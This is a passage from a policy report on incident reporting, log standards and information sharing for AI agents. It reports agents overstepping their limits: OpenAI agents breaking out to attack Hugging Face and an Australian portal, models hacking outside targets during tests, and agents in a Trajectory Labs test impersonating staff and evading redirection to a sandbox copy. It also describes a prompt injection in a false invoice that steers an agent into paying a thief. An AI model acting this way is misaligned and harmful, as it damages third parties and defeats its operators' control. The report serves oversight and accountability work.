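| Clients affected | 1,200 | Every refund, and the search that selected the mistaken ones |
| Type of incident | System failure | The agent's tool calls and the bank's access logs |
| Root cause | Software malfunction | The text the model received, the model version and the harness settings |
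| Cost | €180,000 | Payment records and staff costs |

A second bank could file an identical report even if its logs contained only entries such as "refund tool called, success", but only the first bank could show an investigator why its agent confused the lists. FIRE and DORA's templates do not standardize the underlying logs. This is deliberate, because a supervisor overseeing hundreds of firms needs a summary and would have little use for millions of log entries.

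The reports do include some technical evidence. DORA's template has a field for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a malicious file or internet address that other firms can search for. Mascellino reports that CISA's new form, launched in November 2026, uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, to describe attackers' actions. CISA expects this to help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. The Artifactory hostname in the Hugging Face case was the kind of detail that could reveal such a connection. But someone still has to find these details in the logs and copy them into the form.

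### The duty to preserve evidence

CIRCIA comes closest to linking incident reports with the logs behind them. The statute requires a company that must report an incident to preserve relevant data. Under the proposed rule, the company would have to keep log entries, forensic traces, network data, communications with the attacker and any forensic reports. It would have to preserve this data from the time it reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred until two years after its last required report.

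The CIRCIA proposal would stop companies from deleting evidence after an incident, but it has two limits that matter for agents. It would not require companies to create records they do not already have. It would also require them to preserve data in its original format, rather than in a common schema, which is sound forensic practice because converting a log can lose information.

If the furniture maker were a water utility covered by CIRCIA, and the fraud were serious enough to report, its duty to preserve evidence would begin only when it discovered the payment after six weeks. By then, the model provider would have deleted the reasoning trace, which it keeps for only 30 days. CIRCIA would work much better in a case like Hugging Face's, where staff detected the attack while the logs were still recent.

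Even this limited duty is unsettled, since the October alert on the final rule lists recordkeeping among the issues still open for comment. Companies have argued that storage adds to their burden. The cost depends a good deal on scope, because keeping the logs of one incident for two years is much cheaper than keeping the logs of all a company's agents.

The company could strengthen the link by including in its first report a hash of the log files it had preserved. The 72-hour deadline would leave it little time to alter the files before hashing them. Neither CIRCIA nor DORA requires such a hash.

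### How well the comparison fits agents

Rules on reporting cyber incidents usually assume an intruder. The first questions on CISA's new form are about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. Hugging Face could have used the form easily, because the agents that attacked it stole credentials and broke into its servers much as people would. OpenAI would have found the same event harder to report, because the agents were its own. "Social engineering" is probably the best category for the false invoice, although the target was software. An agent that deletes a customer database because it misreads an instruction fits none of the categories.

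Legal definitions of a cyber incident differ on whether they cover accidents. CIRCIA builds on a definition in US law that describes an incident as something that jeopardises information or a computer system "without lawful authority". If an agent deletes a database using permissions that a company gave it, the company could argue that the agent had that authority. The SEC has said that its rule can cover accidents. NIS2 and DORA include system failures with no malicious cause, so their definitions fit the deleted database best.

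Some harm involves no breach or system failure. A hiring agent that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity may run without interruption, keep its data secure and produce the kind of output the company expects. Most cyber rules apply to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and none of these has clearly occurred. The people who could recognise the harm are the applicants and specialists in discrimination law, who do not normally work in a security team.

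Cyber regulators have experience with evidence spread across several firms. Under DORA, a bank must report an incident even if it began at a cloud provider, and the bank's contract must require the provider to help when an incident occurs. A similar clause could require a model provider to preserve a reasoning trace at a deployer's request. But a bank knows who its provider is, whereas Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and for nine days did not know that OpenAI was involved. Only a body that received reports from both companies, with enough technical detail to match the reports, could have made the connection for the companies.

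The comparison is weakest for behaviour that may recur in every copy of a model. Suppose the hidden line in the false invoice works against a widely used model, and 1,000 companies each lose $48,000. Together they lose $48 million, but each loss is too small to reach most thresholds. DORA treats small incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. But it adds up only the incidents at one firm, so 1,000 firms with one incident each would remain below the threshold.

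Rules on software vulnerabilities are a better guide for such cases. When attackers exploit a flaw in a product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to report it, because the manufacturer can repair every copy. The developer of an AI model is in a similar position, but may not be able to make such a precise repair. Engineers can often find and replace the faulty lines of a program, whereas retraining a model that follows a hidden instruction in 46 of 50 runs might only reduce that to three. A report on a model would therefore need to give the version, the conditions and how often the behaviour occurs, and someone would have to test the next version too.

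### Are the existing rules enough?

One can reasonably argue against creating a separate reporting system for agents. Many of the most serious incidents will involve stolen credentials, leaked data or disrupted services, and cyber rules already cover these whether the attacker is a person or an agent. Cyber agencies also have secure channels and trained analysts, which a new AI office would need years to develop. CIRCIA became law in 2022 and its main reporting duty is still not in force, so the first reports under a new statute might not arrive before 2030. A new statute would also add another form to the dozens that American companies already face. Anyone worried about agents could instead ask CISA to add a few questions to the form it has just revised.

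The argument is persuasive for break-ins. It is much weaker for the hiring agent, the misread instruction and the 1,000 small frauds, because adding a question to a form doesn't help if nobody is required to fill it in. Existing rules also mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident. This makes sense for a break-in, because the victim has the best evidence and the attacker will not report. With agents, the developer often has the more revealing records and is the only one who can change the model, but it may not have suffered an incident itself.

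It is probably better to keep breaches under the cyber rules and add report fields for the agent, the model version, the developer and any correlation identifier. CISA could then send the relevant part of each report to the developer and check whether the same model version appears in many small cases. Harm without a breach would need its own reporting trigger, but the reports could use the same fields and staged deadlines. Even with both changes, companies might not have recorded enough to answer the questions.

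## Why do some logging standards get adopted and others not?

Whether companies record enough to answer an investigator's questions depends partly on which formats they adopt, and even a well-designed schema can go unused. Several earlier standards for logs and similar data are old enough to show why. They differ in who pushed for the standard, who pays for the records and who gains from them:

| Standard | Who pushed for it | Who pays | Who gains most | Result so far |
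|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Monitoring and cloud companies | Companies that run the software, and vendors that lend engineers | Companies that run the software | Very wide use |
| OCSF | Security and cloud companies | Vendors that convert their logs | Security teams with products from many vendors | Growing support, unknown volume |
| STIX and TAXII | The US government, then an industry body | Whoever prepares the information | Other organisations | Wide support in products, uneven sharing |
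| Memorandum M-21-31 | The White House | Federal agencies | Agencies and federal investigators | Most agencies missed the deadline |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The SEC | Mostly brokers | The SEC and other market regulators | Complete after 14 years, now facing an overhaul |

### Adoption through shared tools

OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as a merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two open-source projects that did much the same job and had split developers between them. Companies that wanted to monitor their software often added code written for one vendor's product, and had to redo that work if they changed vendors. OpenTelemetry supplies free code libraries, common field names and a program called the Collector, which forwards telemetry to any product that accepts the format. A company that uses it can change vendors without changing its own software, and gets this benefit even if it never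 shows its records to outsiders.

Vendors lost some of their hold over customers, but they no longer each had to maintain their own monitoring code for every programming language. They now compete over what they can do with the same telemetry, as one vendor's chief architect put it in CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). CNCF, a non-profit that hosts widely used open-source projects, moved OpenTelemetry to its highest maturity level on 21 May 2026, after an outside security audit and a review of the project's governance.

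By then OpenTelemetry had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. Downloads are a better measure of use, though they far exceed the number of users because automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program. Over the previous twelve months, developers and their tools had downloaded the main JavaScript package more than 1.36 billion times and the Python one more than 1.3 billion times. The packages produce no telemetry until a developer installs further software. But monthly downloads of both reached record highs in April 2026, and CNCF names Anthropic, Bloomberg and Capital One among the companies that rely on OpenTelemetry.

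The download figures are for OpenTelemetry as a whole, so they do not show how many companies use it to record agents' actions. The group that writes OpenTelemetry's AI conventions started only in April 2024, according to Greptime. Developers can now trace a Python program's calls to OpenAI models by adding one line of code.

OCSF, the schema for security events, grew in a similar way, but its main attraction is that it makes those events easier to analyze. A large company can have more than a hundred security products, many with their own log formats. If ten products each feed five analysis tools directly, engineers may need 10 × 5 = 50 translators. With a common format, they need at most one per product and one per tool, or 10 + 5 = 15, and none for products that already use the format.

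Splunk, AWS, IBM and 15 other companies launched OCSF in 2022. A year later, Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release* reported that over 145 organisations and 435 individuals were taking part. OCSF joined the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in November 2024, and by 2026 AWS counted more than 1,280 contributors from 200 organisations. The number of individuals had roughly tripled, while the number of organisations had grown by less than half. Much of the growth therefore probably came from organisations already involved.

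Neither company says how much data its customers store in OCSF. The best public evidence of use is the products that large vendors have built on it, starting with Amazon Security Lake, which collects a company's security logs in one place. Customers of these products get OCSF records without having to choose a schema. AWS, which sells such products, reports that connecting a new log source can now take hours instead of weeks.

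In December 2025, member states of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, supported ratifying OCSF as an international standard, with ratification planned by June 2026. Such standards are voluntary unless a government requires them, so the direct effect may be small. The backing could still help purchasing departments that would rather ask for an international standard than a vendor-led project.

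### Sharing threat information

STIX is a format for describing threats, such as a malicious web address or a group of attackers. TAXII is a protocol for sending those descriptions between organisations. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed both standards with support from the Department of Homeland Security. The standards body OASIS took them over in 2015. Many security products support them, and the department used them to build Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange for agencies and companies.

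In *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about six million STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of them, although STIX can also describe attackers, campaigns and defences. Only 0.09% of the indicators, which are meant to help others spot an attack, came with a detection rule that security software could run. Nineteen percent of the entries on attackers contained incorrect information.

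Government sharing was uneven too. The number of indicators passing through the free exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the formats had not become harder to use. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, who reported the drop in 2024, said it happened partly because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing.

The effort a standard requires and who benefits from it explain much of the difference in adoption. Software can extract a web address from a log automatically, but an analyst has to write and test a detection rule. The organisation that pays the analyst already knows about the attack, so most of the benefit goes to others.

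### The federal logging memorandum

Governments can also order organisations to keep logs. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through an update from the software company SolarWinds, and many agencies lacked the logs to trace what the hackers had done. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, responded in August 2021 with Memorandum M-21-31. OMB graded agencies on four levels:

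| Level | Rating | Deadline | What the agency must have in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | None | Has not fully met the most critical requirements |
| EL1 | Basic | August 2022 | The most critical kinds of log |
| EL2 | Intermediate | February 2023 | More kinds of log, a published standard log structure and inspection of encrypted data |
| EL3 | Advanced | August 2023 | Every kind of log, with monitoring of user behaviour and automated responses |

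Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in searchable storage and a further 18 months in cheaper archives. When the last deadline passed, only three of 23 agencies had reached EL3 and 17 were still at EL0, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information.

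These grades probably make agencies look worse than they were. An agency and all its components had to meet every requirement to reach a level, so one bureau with old equipment could keep an entire department at a lower level. OMB later credited the memorandum with improving basic capabilities across the government.

OMB nevertheless rescinded it in May 2026. The new memorandum says that storing "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) explains that agencies now need at least six months of searchable logs with synchronised timestamps, readily accessible to their main security centre. Beyond that minimum, each agency decides what to collect according to its risks. Each agency also reports the percentage of its systems at each level, so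 one old system no longer determines the whole agency's grade.

Under the new memorandum, the agency and CISA or the FBI settle the format for sharing logs with investigators. This is more flexible, but they may end up negotiating the format during an attack. CyberScoop reported that one analyst questioned the decision to withdraw the old rules before the details of the new ones were ready.

### Logs at an extra charge

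In 2023, hackers linked to China stole email from American officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for other people's mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, reported that the hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

The State Department discovered the theft in June 2023 through an alert its staff had written for unusual entries in MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when someone opens or downloads a message. At the time, Microsoft offered this log only with its more expensive licences, so an organisation with a cheaper licence could have had its emails stolen without any record that anyone had read them.

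Each customer had to decide whether to pay for the log before knowing of any attack, and would consider only its own likely losses. But the State Department's discovery also led Microsoft to warn the other victims. When one customer's logs help protect many others, customers who decide separately tend to buy too few.

Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would include this log and others in its cheaper licences and double the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days. Federal News Network reported that CISA and Microsoft first tried the free logs with a few agencies and later extended them to all agencies. M-21-31 had been in force for almost two years when the theft occurred, but it had left each agency to cover a cost that the free logs later removed.

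Microsoft's own records were also incomplete. It could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, and said it no longer had logs that might have shown this.

Companies that use AI agents face similar decisions. A model provider could charge extra to store full requests and reasoning traces for longer than 30 days, and the furniture maker might reasonably decline, since it has no reason to expect a false invoice. The bank, the police and other customers who face the same hidden instructions would then lack the record.

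### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The American stock market has a much stricter mandate, an audit trail that the SEC proposed after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Shares temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value that day, with some falling to a dollar and others rising above $100,000. According to Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that supports the audit trail, the SEC needed months to reconstruct what had happened, largely because it lacked the data and tools. The SEC made its proposal only 20 days after the crash, so its staff had probably been planning it already.

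At the time, regulators had one audit trail for Nasdaq shares and another for options, both of which came out of settlements with the SEC. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining such sources as slow and prone to error. Staff had to convert the data into one format, and some sources shared no field that could link their records. Investigators of agent incidents face the same two problems.

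In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single system for tracking orders. Brokers and exchanges must report each time an order is created, passed on, changed, cancelled or executed. Each of them gives the order an identifier. The central database uses these identifiers to link the reports in sequence, which the SEC calls a "daisy chain", and then assigns a single number to the whole sequence. If an investor's order passes through two brokers before reaching an exchange, a regulator can therefore follow it without asking any of the three for records.

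The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but work went slowly. In 2020 the SEC set milestones with financial penalties for missing them, and the exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal. Regulators now use it to see orders that traders cancelled, which they need to detect "spoofing", where a trader misleads others by placing orders without intending to complete them. The SEC has also used the data to write new rules. FINRA retired its older audit trail in 2021, once the new data met set standards of accuracy and reliability.

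The system has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 it estimated about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Volume explains much of the increase. The plan anticipated 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. The cost of each record actually fell:

- Planned: $55.8 million ÷ 14.6 trillion = about $3.80 per million records
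- Actual: $248 million ÷ 154 trillion = about $1.60 per million records

This comparison is rough because it uses a 2025 budget with 2024 volumes. Still, it suggests that a regulator can overestimate the cost per record but badly underestimate the total cost if it expects too few records.

Brokers blame how the system divides costs and control. SIFMA (2026) calculates that they pay at least 80% of the costs, yet they have no vote on how the system operates. The exchanges and FINRA have the votes, and the SEC, which pays nothing, effectively decides what the system collects. SIFMA represents the brokers, so it has an interest in this argument, but the incentives it describes are real. Costs fell once the SEC and the exchanges made a serious effort to reduce them. By March 2026, the 2026 budget was down to about $147 million.

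Disputes over who should pay have also led to lawsuits. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court found that the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged the new model, and in July the Eleventh Circuit (2026) refused to suspend it while the case continues.

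Privacy was a separate dispute, because the original plan would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers into the database. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and the names and addresses of Americans in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held. A regulator can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but must ask a broker for the name. Many of those requests go through an older system, which critics fault for sending social security numbers unencrypted, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

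On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would still have to submit substantially the same data. Brokers, FINRA and several exchanges had supported public funding, which would save all of them money. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that the proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to store the synchronisation logs for three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the existing rule applies until the SEC replaces it.

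Even a complete audit trail covers only firms that must report. SIFMA warns that if people can trade digital versions of shares outside registered exchanges and brokers, regulators will again see only some of the trading. The gap could be much larger for AI agents, because anyone can run an open-weight model on a private computer, whereas nearly all trading in American shares passes through registered firms.

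### Where agent schemas stand

Agent schemas share OpenTelemetry's main advantage, which is that the company writing the records also uses them. Developers need to know why an agent is slow, expensive or stuck, so they have good reason to record model calls, tool names, errors and token counts. They have less reason to record who approved a payment or what authority the agent had, because this rarely helps anyone fix a bug. If such fields stay optional, developers will probably seldom fill them in, as happened with STIX's detection rules. Harness makers could avoid this by having the approval window automatically record the approval and the text the person saw, so that nobody has to do extra work.

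Default settings currently favour privacy and low cost over evidence. Companies can adopt OpenTelemetry with a line of code and never turn on the setting that records contents, just as many Microsoft customers never bought the premium logs. A harness could record the complete arguments by default for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and changes to access rights, and leave recording of other contents off. Turning on full recording everywhere would be a poor solution, given what happened with M-21-31.

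Tests of whether products follow the schemas would need to check more than the format. OCSF lets software check that each value has the right type, and OpenTelemetry's graduation included a security audit, but neither ensures that a record includes the account number of a payment. A more useful test would run a harness through a scripted task in which the agent receives a fake invoice, asks for approval and makes a payment. The tester would then try to answer a fixed list of questions from the log alone. The test could also check whether the log can be converted to another schema without losing the payment reference. FINRA did something comparable when it kept its old audit trail running until the new data was good enough.

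The schemas also differ in stability. OCSF maintains strict backward compatibility, according to AWS, so companies can adopt its AI profile without much fear of having to start again. OpenTelemetry's AI conventions were still changing in 2026, and in May Greptime found no public timetable for a stable version. Datadog, a large monitoring company, has not waited and already supports the newer field names. But a late change can force adopters to redo their work. When STIX's second version replaced the original file format with an incompatible one, organisations had to rewrite or replace software that already worked.

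A regulator can write a rule before a schema is stable by separating the information it requires from the format companies use to record it. Rule 613 lists the events that brokers must report, while separate technical specifications define each field and can change without a new rule. A rule on agents could similarly require the amount, recipient, time, model version and approval for each payment, and accept any published schema that includes them.

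The main thing agent schemas lack is someone to insist on them. Existing AI laws don't require any particular schema. Customers have some influence. In a survey by the monitoring company Elastic, cited by Greptime, 89% of organisations using OpenTelemetry in live systems rated vendors' compliance with it as "critical" or "very important". But these customers want to be able to switch products and may not care about approval fields. Banks, insurers and government agencies have stronger reasons to ask for evidence, and could write the required fields and storage periods into their contracts for agents. Government customers helped persuade Microsoft to stop charging extra for its logs, but only after a serious theft.

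Legal mandates can reach companies whose customers don't ask for standardized logs. The audit trail suggests that a mandate works better with a precise list of events and a penalty for delay, and that whoever decides what to collect should bear some of the cost. A mandate should also account for volume from the start, because agents' tool calls could multiply as quickly as stock market orders did. Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes 400 tool calls a day, of which eight are payments. A rule limited to payments would cover 2% of its calls, including the one that sent $48,000 to the thief. It would miss the search, reading and memory steps that led to that payment, so a regulator might also require companies to keep the rest of the trace for any payment to a new account.

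## Who would see the records, and why would companies share them?

A rule could require the furniture maker to keep the trace of every payment to a new account, but the bank, the model provider and other customers might still never see it. So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves when to tell others what their agents did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases. After one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

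Others can learn a lot from an early disclosure. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed industry plan for sharing is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations, proposed it after forming on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself led the drafting. The Linux Foundation published the draft on 4 August as a request for comments.

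Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would agree to report: an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". This matters because operators often think an agent is working in a closed test. Three of Anthropic's models attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and under SAFE that error would not excuse Anthropic from reporting the incident.

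A company can check these triggers against its logs more easily than it can judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased, as California's law requires. But the triggers all concern security, so the false invoice would probably not qualify, because the agent paid with the furniture maker's own authority and revealed nothing confidential. The furniture maker could still file a report through FLARE-AI.

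Members would also report certain near misses. In Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that these would be the most valuable reports. The press covers breaches, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probed a boundary and failed to cross it, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about them.

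After an incident, members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, which is much more than OpenTelemetry records by default. Press accounts of the draft mention no common schema for this evidence, so two members could preserve everything required and still submit records in different formats that investigators would have to convert by hand.

The deadlines come in stages, as they do in the cyber rules:

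| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour notice, and Axios reports the other four. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes reviews covering models, safeguards, tools, monitoring and the people involved, and suggests that SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for anyone to reuse.

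Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", but they would not give up any powers. According to *Flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary from the web automation company TinyFish, the draft states that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". A member that frankly reports its own mistakes to SAFE would therefore have no special protection if a regulator or victim later took it to court.

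### What has happened since August

SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and there is no public sign that SAFE has begun collecting reports.

The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, including Amazon, BlackRock and Visa. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, and none of them has announced joining since. Those three companies hold the transcripts of the best-known breakouts of 2026. Without these companies as members, SAFE would hear about such incidents mainly from the victims, who often know what happened to their servers but not why. In July, for example, it could have received Hugging Face's log but not the reasoning traces.

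The US government has meanwhile set up its own channels. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, and share near misses as well as incidents with them.

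The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The takeover of Artifactory in early July seems to fit. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection, so the false invoice falls outside this channel too.

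### Two aviation systems

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He also compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it observes everything the agent does. But aviation uses the two for different purposes. ASRS collects people's accounts of what went wrong and does not depend on recorder data.

Aviation rules require airliners to carry flight recorders and specify what they record, so an airline cannot choose to record less. After an accident, official investigators read the recordings, and the airline cannot decide who sees them. In the United States, federal law also forbids accident investigators from publishing the cockpit audio and restricts its use in lawsuits, so pilots accept constant recording on the understanding that few people will hear it.

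ASRS is voluntary. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using it. He once flew through the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day. He reported it to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and which protected his identity. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity from punishment by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

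According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, reporters must file within ten days to qualify for this immunity, and they receive proof of filing. The immunity covers inadvertent violations, not accidents or crimes. Pilots and others have filed more than a million reports, and ASRS has never exposed a reporter's identity.

| | Flight recorder | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
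| Duty | Required by law on airliners | Voluntary | Voluntary to join; members agree to report |
| Content | Standard measurements and cockpit sound | A person's own account | Prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials |
| Who receives it | Official accident investigators | NASA | A neutral body whose governance is still undecided |
| Identity | Known to investigators | Removed before the report enters the database | Confidential first report; a public report may follow |
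| Protection | Limits on the use of cockpit audio | Limited immunity from FAA penalties | None |
| What others learn | A public accident report | A public database and bulletins | Recommendations, and possibly tests and detection rules |

SAFE asks for evidence as detailed as a flight recorder's, through a voluntary channel like ASRS. Like ASRS, it offers confidentiality, covers near misses and emphasizes learning over blame. But it lacks the legal duty and standard format that make flight recorders reliable, and the independent custodian and immunity that make pilots willing to report to NASA.

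Another difference is that ASRS takes reports from individuals, whereas SAFE is built around organisations. An OpenAI employee who was worried about the message board in June could have described it in a few lines to a body like ASRS, without waiting for the company to decide that it mattered. People hold back when they fear blame. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan interviewed 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers and found the laboratory workers extremely reluctant to report incidents. The study is small, but an engineer who has to report a colleague's mistake through the legal department is in much the same position.

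Air traffic controllers can also see on radar when an aircraft strays into the wrong airspace, so a pilot who does not report it may be caught anyway. One reader of Accascina's article objected that an AI oversight body has no equivalent. This weakens the case for voluntary reporting, because immunity is worth little to a company that does not expect to be caught.

Boitano's comparison with the harness is also flawed because the deployer usually controls the harness and its settings, while an airline cannot reconfigure its recorders as it likes. An agent that breaks out, as OpenAI's did, may also continue operating from a machine where the harness records nothing, so investigators would need the victim's logs as well.

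### Reasons to report and reasons to stay silent

Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams do exchange information about attacks, but experience with STIX suggests that they mostly share what they can with little sacrifice.

Companies may also publish because they expect someone else to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test by Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, which gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden pages, tried to attack the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and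 twice went back to the real one. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no law required it. Neely attributes their openness to each being certain that the other would publish. That pressure works only where a victim notices the attack and can identify its source, so it does not apply to near misses inside one company's network, which no outsider sees.

Legal liability is the strongest reason for a company not to report an incident. As Hoefer observes, a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent probes a stranger's server and fails to get in. A report would save 200 other companies an average of $10,000 each, or $2 million in all. The reporting company would gain perhaps $10,000 from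 advice on the repair, but it sees a 5% chance that the report will lead to a lawsuit costing $3 million. That is an expected cost of $150,000, so the company doesn't report. If legal protection reduced the chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $6,000, less than the $10,000 gain.

One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it reports. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommended pilot schemes in its September brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In November, the White House task force urged federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Agencies can agree not to use their own powers, but they cannot stop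 a customer or a hacked company from suing.

If a safe harbour covered the underlying logs, the victim of an agent might be unable to prove negligence. A narrower rule could keep the company's analysis for the shared body out of court while leaving the original logs available through ordinary legal procedures. It could also deny protection for deliberate misconduct and late reports, as ASRS does by excluding crimes and giving pilots ten days to report. The narrower rule would reassure companies less, but voters might reasonably object to giving more protection to a developer whose agents have just hacked someone.

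### Information sharing and incident reporting

The leading developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

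The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a definition. The Forum wants these definitions to be narrow, with most near misses left to voluntary channels. In slides under the same title at a NIST workshop in May 2026, it said that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

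The Forum mainly argues that people share less when sharing can get them into trouble. If a developer describes a near miss to its competitors and the description itself triggers a duty to report, its lawyers will advise it not to share the next one. A broad duty could also give officials too many reports of little value.

GovAI, by contrast, would make reporting near misses mandatory, including those that arise during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face case supports GovAI's position, since a company cannot voluntarily report a near miss that its staff have not reported to its own leaders. The Forum's members would also bear the burden of any new reporting duty, which is a reason to treat their preference for a narrow one with some caution.

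A law could reconcile the two positions by requiring a brief notice of defined near misses, such as an agent gaining administrator access it was never given, and leaving the detailed technical exchange voluntary. It could also specify that sharing information never triggers a duty by itself, though an event that meets the definition would still have to be reported. Aviation works roughly this way. International rules require states to run a mandatory reporting system and encourage them to run a voluntary one beside it, according to *Safety Occurrence Reporting*, an aviation reference page. CSET has proposed a similar combination for AI.

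Neither the Forum nor SAFE currently includes all the parties to an incident like July's. OpenAI belongs to the Forum and Hugging Face helped draft SAFE, so the two companies would still have had no shared channel for comparing a hostname.

### What full records would expose

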